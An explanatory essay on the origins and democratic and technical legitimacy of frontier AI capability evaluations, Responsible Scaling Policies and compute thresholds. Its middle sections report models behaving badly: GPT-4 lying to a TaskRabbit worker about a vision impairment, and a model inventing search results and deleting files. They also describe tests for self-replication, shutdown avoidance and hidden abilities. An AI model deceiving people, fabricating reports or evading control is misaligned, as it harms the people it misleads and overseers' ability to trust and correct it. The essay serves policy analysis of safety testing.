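# Frontier AI evaluations and compute governance: where they came from and whether they are legitimate

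## What the tools are and what legitimacy means

Governments and AI companies oversee the most capable AI models mainly with two tools. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. Compute thresholds set an amount of computing power used in training above which extra legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Thresholds are part of compute governance, which uses control over AI chips and training compute, or information about them, to achieve policy goals.

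AI affects nearly everyone, but a small number of researchers drew up the early versions of these tests and compute thresholds, and many of them gave priority to preventing human extinction. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which made the case for testing, had 21 authors from 12 institutions, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and small research non-profits. Less had been written about thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cited only four works that treated compute as a means of governing AI and suggested thresholds. Heim had co-written at least two of the four, and Markus Anderljung, the lead author of another, also co-wrote the paper on testing. Whether rules with this origin can rightly bind everyone else depends partly on what the tools measure and partly on what makes a rule legitimate.

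### Frontier models and the tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capability is at or near the highest any model has reached so far. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, translate, program and answer questions across many subjects. A model loses frontier status as better ones appear. Shevlane and colleagues also require the model to differ from others in scale, design or mix of abilities, because researchers understand novel models less well. They concede that ranking models by overall capability takes many judgement calls about which tests to include and how to weight them.

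Lawmakers have preferred to set thresholds by training compute, which is easier to check. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety duties of large AI developers, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The count includes later fine-tuning, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. The European Union's AI Act uses both capability and compute. It places extra duties on models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains.

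Testers measure models in several ways, which differ in what they let a regulator infer. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Meta, for example, reported that its largest Llama 3 model scored 96.8% on school mathematics problems and 89% on short programming tasks. Such scores show competence but give little direct information about harm.

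A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a harm and works back to the abilities needed to cause it. Shevlane and colleagues list nine areas, from cyber-offence and weapons acquisition to persuasion and political strategy. For weapons, testers check whether the model could give a person usable instructions for building a biological weapon. For "self-proliferation", they check whether it could escape its computing environment, earn money and rent machines to run copies of itself. These evaluations overlap with ordinary benchmarks, since an attacker needs many of the same programming skills as an honest engineer.

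Shevlane and colleagues use the term "alignment evaluation" for a test of a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. Such a test might check whether the model resists being shut down, or pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it. A model that can write working malware but refuses every request to do so has the capability but not the disposition. Shevlane and colleagues recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own. Refusals therefore don't lower the rating, but they count later, when the developer has to show that the safeguards are strong enough for release.

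The result of a capability test also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, or train it further on the task. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's abilities as much as increasing training compute 5-fold to 20-fold would. A tester who examines the model without these improvements may therefore miss an ability that a determined user could bring out later. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a negative result shows only that the testers' efforts did not bring it out.

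Companies tie such results to action through if-then commitments, which are promises to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model shows a stated capability. A company publishes these promises in a frontier safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Some governments run their own testing bodies, known as AI safety institutes, such as AISI in the United Kingdom and CAISI in the United States.

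### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. If it runs at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

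Nobody outside a company can watch the chips run, but a short formula gives a good estimate from two facts about the model. The derivation appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. With N parameters, that makes 2N operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N for each token, and over D tokens it comes to:

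C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP. The formula leaves out some compute that grows with the length of text the model handles at once. This amount is small for the large models the derivation covers.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which the company released in July 2024, makes a convenient case because Meta published the inputs in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters, and its main training run used 15.6 trillion tokens:

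C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. About 200,000 A100 chips running at their rated speed would need a week to perform that many operations. The figure is almost four times the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American threshold of 10^26, which Executive Order 14110 introduced in 2023 and California's SB 53 later reused. Meta judged the model comparable to GPT-4, then one of the leading systems. It was therefore a frontier model in 2024 by the capability definition, though it would not be one under California's definition.

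Parameter count alone would be a poor substitute for this calculation. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, compares two models with 8 billion parameters each. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The other, Qwen3-8B, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 36 times as much. The first model would fall below the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the European Commission's guidelines use to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

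Developers still have to choose what to count. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, and *UberWeb* follows the usual practice of counting only the parameters active for each token. Counting all the parameters would give a much larger number. Researchers have also differed over whether N should include the parameters that convert input tokens into numbers, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes. A recital of the AI Act suggests including training after the main run, while Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because fine-tuning in 2024 usually came to about 1% of the main run's compute.

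None of these choices would have moved the Llama model across either threshold, though they could matter for a model close to one. The growth of training compute matters more. Heim and Koessler estimate that it has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that rate the largest training runs would cover the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds in about 20 months.

### Existential risk and the community concerned with it

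An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual argument for placing AI among such risks. It holds that as AI systems become more capable, they will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Because training methods are imperfect, some of these goals may conflict with human welfare, and a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources. Frontier tests also cover smaller harms. Shevlane and colleagues call harms "extreme" if they cause at least tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a threshold far below extinction. Official texts nonetheless include the fear that humans could lose control of AI. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user (Emerging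 Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), and the European Commission lists loss of control among the systemic risks of advanced models, alongside risks to fundamental rights.

The existential-risk community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations that prioritise preventing such outcomes. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The community's boundaries are hard to define, and concern about AI catastrophe extends beyond it. In a 2022 survey cited by Shevlane and colleagues, 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The community overlaps heavily with the field of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the field's leaders have growing influence with policymakers, and that people in the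 field often treat catastrophic risks from future systems as central and bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to this division because it affects whom governments regard as safety experts, and they want researchers on both kinds of harm to take part in political discussions.

### Legitimacy as belief and as justification

*Legitimacy*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, defines legitimacy as a ruling body's standing to exercise authority and power. The word has two meanings that people often confuse. A rule is legitimate in the descriptive sense if the people under it believe it is rightful, and in the normative sense if it is rightful, whatever they believe.

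The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that people accept an order out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Philosophers such as John Rawls and Joseph Raz use the normative sense and ask what justifies coercion or authority. Rawls also distinguished legitimacy from justice, so a legitimate institution could still produce an unjust law. By the same reasoning, a legislature could have the right to set a compute threshold and still set it at the wrong level. The political theorist David Beetham took a position between the two camps, holding that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of those subject to it, not merely when they accept it.

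Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies the descriptive sense to AI, defining legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. Abiri separates this from alignment, the technical aim of making AI systems pursue the right objectives safely. A system can perform well while the public still questions its makers' right to choose the objectives. Abiri's main example is social media. Platforms greatly widened access to speech, but many people came to doubt that a handful of companies should set the rules for it. Meta responded with the Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews content decisions. Abiri argues that such a body can make the decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify Meta's power to set the rules.

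Abiri proposes three principles for law that would earn public recognition. "Integration" means making rules in venues that a society already treats as authoritative, such as legislatures and agencies. "Familiarity" means giving rules and reasons in forms that ordinary people know how to use, such as a plain-language rulebook with a log of changes. "Contestation" means that people can challenge a decision before an impartial reviewer who can change it. The principles rest on a contrast between thin legality, which is the outward forms of law such as published and stable rules, and thick legality, in which a political community writes the rules and can regard them as its own.

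Abiri cites survey research from China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that thin legality, the mere legal form of a policy, raised its perceived legitimacy even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair procedure had a larger effect. The finding supports Abiri's claim that law can shape recognition, but it also shows a limit of the descriptive sense of legitimacy. If people will accept censorship as rightful because it takes legal form, then evidence that they accept a rule on AI cannot establish that the rule deserves acceptance. Few people outside the field are likely to have any opinion on 10^25 FLOP, so judging the legitimacy of compute thresholds depends mostly on the normative questions.

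### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists who study the European Union have broken the normative question into parts. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, began from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, requires that binding decisions originate in the real preferences of those they bind. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, requires that decisions serve the common interest and solve problems that individuals and markets cannot solve alone. It also calls for safeguards against majorities that abuse minorities and officials who favour their own clients.

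*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between the input and the output. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) judges that process by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to outside interests. Efficacy here means competent administration, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy to work.

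For the European threshold, input legitimacy depends on whether elected representatives chose 10^25 understanding what it meant or ratified a number others supplied. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether outsiders could find out who proposed the number and argue against it. Output legitimacy depends on whether the threshold identifies the models that need scrutiny.

Schmidt argues that participation, results and process can't substitute for one another equally. Strong participation and good results can each make up for a lack of the other. Good process can't make up for a lack of either, but bad process can discredit both. When the European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracts, the scandal overshadowed its achievements and gave critics of the EU new arguments. If Schmidt is right, an AI company or safety institute that publishes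 its test methods and invites comments has improved its process, but it still needs authorisation and tests that work.

Scharpf also questions who "the people" are. An interest-rate decision by the German central bank could put people out of work in France, where nobody had authorised it. AI rules have the same problem on a larger scale. California's legislature answers to Californians, but people in many countries use models from companies based there and are affected by a threshold they had no vote on.

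### Democratic and technical legitimacy

A rule has democratic legitimacy when the people it affects, or their representatives, authorised it and can contest it. This draws mainly on input and throughput legitimacy. A rule has technical legitimacy when its measurements are sound enough to justify the power officials exercise based on them. This overlaps with output legitimacy but differs from it, because a threshold might cover the right models for a few years by luck, and an accurate test might feed into a rule that nobody enforces.

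Raz's theory helps explain why measurement bears on authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz holds that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A developer already has a strong reason not to release a model that could cause mass deaths. A rule improves on the developer's own judgement only if it identifies such models more accurately.

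The central issue for tests is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users claim it measures. A multiple-choice virology exam is a valid test of biological-weapons danger only if high scores go together with the ability to help someone make a weapon. A measurement must be sounder to justify a heavy duty than a modest one. Heim and Koessler regard compute as a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so they would let it trigger notification and further testing but generally not determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

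Neither form of legitimacy can replace the other. A legislature cannot make a bad test valid by voting for it. Even a perfect test would show only how dangerous a model is, not how much danger a society should accept in exchange for the benefits, or who should decide.

### Influence, agenda-setting and capture

One way a group can shape a rule is through influence, which means the decision would have gone differently without the group's efforts. After critics objected to California's SB 53, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the annual revenue at which a developer counts as "large" from $100 million to $500 million. An Assembly committee analysis attributes these changes to "opposition concerns".

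Agenda-setting happens earlier and affects which problems and options decision-makers consider at all. After vetoing SB 53's predecessor, California's governor convened an expert working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Another analysis from the California Assembly describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations. The experts gave the legislature the framework it worked from, although they had no vote there.

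Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to govern. It would be capture, for example, if the largest AI companies persuaded an agency to require a test that made nobody safer and that no smaller rival could afford. Capture is harder to prove than the other two charges because it requires showing who gained and at whose expense. The amendments to SB 53 spared developers some costs, but that alone doesn't prove capture, since legislators may have thought the audits premature or needed the votes to pass any bill. Researchers with no stake in the AI companies can also strongly influence a regulator for their own reasons without capturing it, even if the companies profit from the result.

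## How dangerous-capability evaluations were proposed and taken up by AI companies

In early 2023 Beth Barnes gave a talk at EA Global, the main conference series of the effective altruism movement, on how testing AI models might prevent human extinction. Within months, AI companies had adopted much of what she proposed as policy. Barnes led ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. Later that year the team became a separate organisation called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

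### From threat model to agreed response

Barnes wanted someone to have the job of examining models and judging whether they could kill everyone. She thought most other testers were running automated benchmarks that took few resources, or looking for early signs of abilities they expected in later models. Her team planned to have many researchers spend months probing a model to determine whether it, or a slightly more capable one, was already an existential risk.

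She first considered why anyone would build a catastrophic system. She thought developers would probably either mistakenly believe it was safe, or know it was risky but expect a rival to do something just as dangerous if they held back. She considered deliberate intent unlikely. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief. It could also ease the competitive pressure if developers had agreed in advance how to respond to a given result, because each could expect the others to stop at the same point.

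ARC Evals planned to repeat the same steps for each generation of models. The team would start with a threat model, the most plausible way the system could cause a catastrophe. It would then work out which abilities the system would need to cause that catastrophe, and turn each one into a concrete task with a threshold for success. As long as a model fell short of the threshold, the team could rule out that group of threats. Once a model crossed it, developers would apply the safeguards they had already agreed on. This reasoning covers only the threats someone has thought of, so Barnes also wanted the team to keep asking why it might be wrong to consider a model safe.

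### The autonomous-replication test

The first threshold was autonomous replication, meaning whether anyone could induce a model, with further training if necessary, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the outside world. Barnes chose this ability because many of the threats she considered plausible for the next few generations of models depended on it. Thieves might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run it elsewhere. Or a program might run the model through the developer's ordinary paid service and go unnoticed among millions of customers. Barnes also expected replication to come before rapid self-improvement, so the test would give some warning of that.

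A language model only produces text, so the testers wrote a small program that let it act on a computer. The model could use three commands. "Delegate" started a new copy of the model and gave it a subtask, "bash" ran code on the server, and "reasoning" let the model write out its thoughts without taking any action. The testers then gave the model tasks that a self-replicating model would need to complete, such as writing a convincing phishing message, renting a server and starting a copy there, or hiring a person to do something in the physical world.

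In one task the model had to improve the program it was running on by adding an indicator of how much more text it could take in. Barnes showed an attempt by text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable models that OpenAI offered to the public. The attempt started sensibly. One copy of the model asked a second to find where the code already dealt with the text limit, and the second copy searched for the term and saved the results to a file. The search found nothing, so the file was empty, but the second copy reported that it had found matches and wrote an invented summary of them for the first copy to work from.

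The model also confused the server, the program and its own weights, and it often deleted every file on the machine. Barnes thought more training might stop it from inventing results but would leave many other problems unfixed. Still, she saw the attempt as a sign of progress in the field. A few years earlier, it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could replicate itself, and now testers could identify the steps at which it failed.

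Barnes based her case for the model's safety entirely on what it couldn't do. It hadn't refused the task, so its dispositions were not reassuring. She expected that a later model might be able to replicate itself but decline to, and that testers would then have to work out whether it was only pretending to be harmless. She hoped training a model hard on a task would expose any ability it was hiding.

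Barnes named several drawbacks. The test would miss a model that could help design a biological weapon but could not operate a computer by itself, and one that slowly pushed millions of users towards the same opinion. It also needed a lot of human labour. Testers couldn't let a model defraud real people, so someone had to make up the victims' replies. For some tasks, people also had to judge whether the model had succeeded, and they sometimes corrected a mistake to see how much further the model would get.

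She was not very worried about the cost, arguing that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could spend a few percent of that on checking whether the resulting model might destroy the world. She was more concerned about subjectivity, because a rule should not depend on whether the auditor likes the company. She proposed writing down exactly what the human testers should do, but accepted that some discretion and trust would always remain.

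She also worried that the tests could do harm by showing people what models could do or by giving them a score to try to raise. ARC Evals therefore planned an oversight board and chose not to publish capabilities or techniques by default. This precaution was reasonable, but it meant outsiders could check little of the work that the standards would be based on.

### The plan to make the tests mandatory

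Barnes thought companies would agree to the standards if the measurements were good enough. She said any reasonable person would sign a promise not to build something that would kill everyone, as long as the promise tracked the real danger and the auditor could be trusted. Companies that doubted the danger might sign too, because a promise that takes effect only at a warning sign would seem a small concession if they expected the sign to come late or never. The main argument for if-then commitments is that people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does.

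Barnes then described how the standards could become law. Researchers would write a very good set of standards before policymakers and governments became much involved, and some "friendly labs" would sign up to them. Once everything was built, the researchers would go to government and say, "okay, now what we want you to do is make this mandatory". She thought this was a promising way to get regulation precise enough to be useful, and added that people are happy to use finished work because it saves them doing it themselves.

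The order of these steps matters for input legitimacy. A legislature that receives a finished standard can amend or reject it, but other people have already chosen which dangers it covers and what counts as a warning. Barnes justified the order by the quality of the resulting rules and did not discuss who had authorised the drafters. She was open about the plan, however. She wasn't sure exactly how it would work, and she hoped it might gain about a year at a time when very capable models could help with safety research.

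### GPT-4 and the papers of 2023

The method first reached the public in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a report on the model's risks and the steps taken to reduce them. OpenAI had given ARC early access to test the model for autonomous replication. According to the system card, the versions ARC tested were ineffective at it in preliminary experiments. In one exercise the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

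The result was weaker evidence than Barnes's definition required, because her threshold included what a model could do after further training, and ARC could not train GPT-4. ARC also lacked the final version, which could handle longer texts than the ones it tested. OpenAI disclosed both limits. The exercise showed that a company would let outsiders look for catastrophic abilities before release, but OpenAI had made no public promise about what it would do if they found any.

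In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues linked evaluation results to decisions. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at AI companies, with ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others included Christiano of ARC and two people from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. They proposed testing at every stage. Before a large training run, developers would examine smaller models for early signs of danger and try to forecast the larger model's capabilities. Worrying results would be grounds for delaying the run, or for pausing it once it had begun. The developer could then investigate the cause, change the training method or train a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues warned against changes that only improved the test scores.

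Shevlane and colleagues proposed that company staff, outside researchers and independent auditors all run tests. Company staff would know the model best and have the deepest access to it. In a mature system, an auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run, and regulation could set a minimum period for testing before release. Shevlane and colleagues also advised companies not to promise investors or customers firm release dates, since a bad test result might force a delay.

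The paper left out what it called structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with wider social, political and economic forces, because testing a model tells us less about them. That was sensible for a paper about testing, but governments later built rules around such tests, and structural risks were harder to fit into those rules.

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung of GovAI and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which made the case for turning such practices into law. Some of the group worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, others worked at universities and policy institutes, and seven had also worked on the May paper. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and that capable models spread quickly. Their proposed standards included risk assessments before release,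 outside scrutiny, and monitoring after release. They called industry self-regulation an important first step but thought governments would have to ensure compliance, possibly by licensing frontier models.

### The first Responsible Scaling Policy and its successors

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, and thanked Barnes's team, ARC Evals, for its help with the commitments. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the team, which was later renamed METR, had introduced the idea of such policies earlier that year. Anthropic, which was friendly with the team, was the first company to adopt one.

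The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic placed its existing models at ASL-2 and described ASL-3 as the next level of risk. The system required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

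At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR found that all twelve policies described safeguards on the use of models, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, eight gave conditions for halting development, and only seven described efforts to elicit a model's full capabilities.

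Most of the twelve policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and six cover AI systems that speed up AI research. Only some cover autonomous replication, the subject of Barnes's first test. Companies also differ in how they decide whether a threshold has been reached. xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions of low, medium, high and critical risk because it considers the science too young for anything more rigid. NVIDIA and Cohere focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophic risks. A legislature could copy the form these policies share, but requiring companies to publish such a policy wouldn't settle how dangerous a model must be before the company acts.

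### An if-then commitment step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, has an entry on known types of chemical and biological weapons. It addresses the threat that a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, makes or obtains such a weapon and uses it. If a model can significantly help that person, and the weapon could do catastrophic damage, the policy calls for a set of safeguards named ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the safeguards and protects the model's weights from theft.

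Anthropic has used several kinds of test to find out whether a model meets the condition. METR reports that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, the company ran trials of how much the model helped novices, checked whether it could automate work needed to acquire a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. A few months later, evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 protections, the first time the company had applied them, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The commitment worked in this case, because Anthropic added costly safeguards before release even though the test had not proved that the model was dangerous.

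A threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI's version measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. A fixed date prevents a company from comparing each model only with its slightly weaker predecessor and finding little change every time.

Anthropic has become less specific about the test. In version 3.4 it says it cannot yet give much detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and it acknowledges that they may disagree about what makes an argument strong. This allows new kinds of evidence, but it also leaves more to the judgement of the people making the argument, the weakness that had worried Barnes.

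### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic had already weakened one promise before 2026. In its 2023 policy, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had published general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

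Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge to pause training if safeguards were not ready. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who explained in an interview that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

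Anthropic explains the argument more fully in its current policy. It says the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for.

This argument is consistent with Barnes's. She had claimed that agreed standards would ease competitive pressure because everyone would stop at the same point, but voluntary policies never produced such an agreement. At the end of 2025, eight companies had conditions for halting development, but the conditions differed and no outside body enforced them. The argument also shows that a unilateral pledge is weak, because stopping harms a company most when its rivals are close behind. Anthropic withdrew the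 pledge because it expected that harm.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the new policy kept the safeguards already in place. The policy moved some stricter measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. One of these is RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting model weights against well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' safeguards when they are more effective and cost about the same. It added regular Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative".

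In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, TheZvi argued that Anthropic had replaced hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic, but still thought it more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to break it silently. In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always allowed for revision, and the company had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But commitments that Anthropic can rewrite give the public little protection, even if the company is clear that it can rewrite them.

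### The research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research and development, the second of which became important almost immediately.

A model can meet this threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of developers' methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and two such years in one would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

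Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

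On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in documents for its planned stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner notes that the day before, the company had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can depend on the pace of research as well as the abilities of one model.

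There is good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after the research has happened. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see its basis, and Anthropic had redacted forecasts for future models from the material METR could publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he said publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to speed up too.

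Under the current policy, once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models' dispositions systematically. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company reached that goal on October 6 for its safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic graded this result itself, though it had published the goal and the method of comparison in advance.

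Anthropic also chose to delay the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, to meet a higher standard of security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in November and said that no incident had prompted it, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defended the view that one careful company can pull its rivals towards better practice by competing with them for staff and customers. But he also asked for binding law, the last step in Barnes's plan. As Mathur describes his proposal, developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or commercial release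 if they judged the risk unacceptable.

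## How computing power became an instrument of AI policy

A regulator can block a training run only if it knows that one is planned. Code and data leave few visible traces, but the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips in large buildings. Researchers began to see this as an opportunity for policy in 2018, five years before Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy. In 2022, the United States became the first country to use chips as a policy tool on a large scale, but its aim was to hold back China, not to check whether models were safe.

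### First statements in 2018

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) complained that writers on AI treated hardware as little more than the cause of recent progress. Hwang argued that hardware comes from fewer places than software and data, is easier for governments to monitor, and is harder for its owners to shield from control. Governments could influence it through export controls, trade policy, subsidies for chip factories and technical standards.

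Hwang was concerned about surveillance, lost jobs, corporate power and conflict between the United States and China. Compute governance therefore began partly as an answer to problems other than extinction risk. Hwang also warned that the opportunity might not last, because new methods could let machines learn from fewer examples and so need less computing power. Anyone worried about losing access to chips would have a reason to develop such methods.

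In May 2018, two months after Hwang's paper, OpenAI published *AI and compute* (2018), in which Amodei, who then worked there, and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems. They found that the compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. If it had doubled every two years, as Moore's law describes for computer chips, it would have grown only sevenfold. Heim and Koessler's later estimate of a fourfold increase each year implies slower growth, with compute doubling about every six months.

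Amodei and Hernandez counted a system's training operations directly when its makers had published enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their maximum speed and running time, and assumed that the chips achieved about a third of that maximum. For AlexNet, an image-recognition system trained in 2012 on two gaming cards for five or six days, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 operations. Training the largest Llama 3 model took roughly 80 million times as many.

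OpenAI called compute "unusually quantifiable", unlike algorithms and data. It advised governments to consider more funding for academic AI research, and it urged early work on safety and misuse. It did not propose limiting access to chips.

### Oxford and Georgetown

Two university groups then took up the subject. Allan Dafoe led Oxford's Governance of AI group, which later became GovAI. In his 2018 research agenda, he asked which norms, institutions and policies could steer AI in a better direction. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied AI mainly as a matter of national security. In 2020, Ben Buchanan of CSET popularised the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute.

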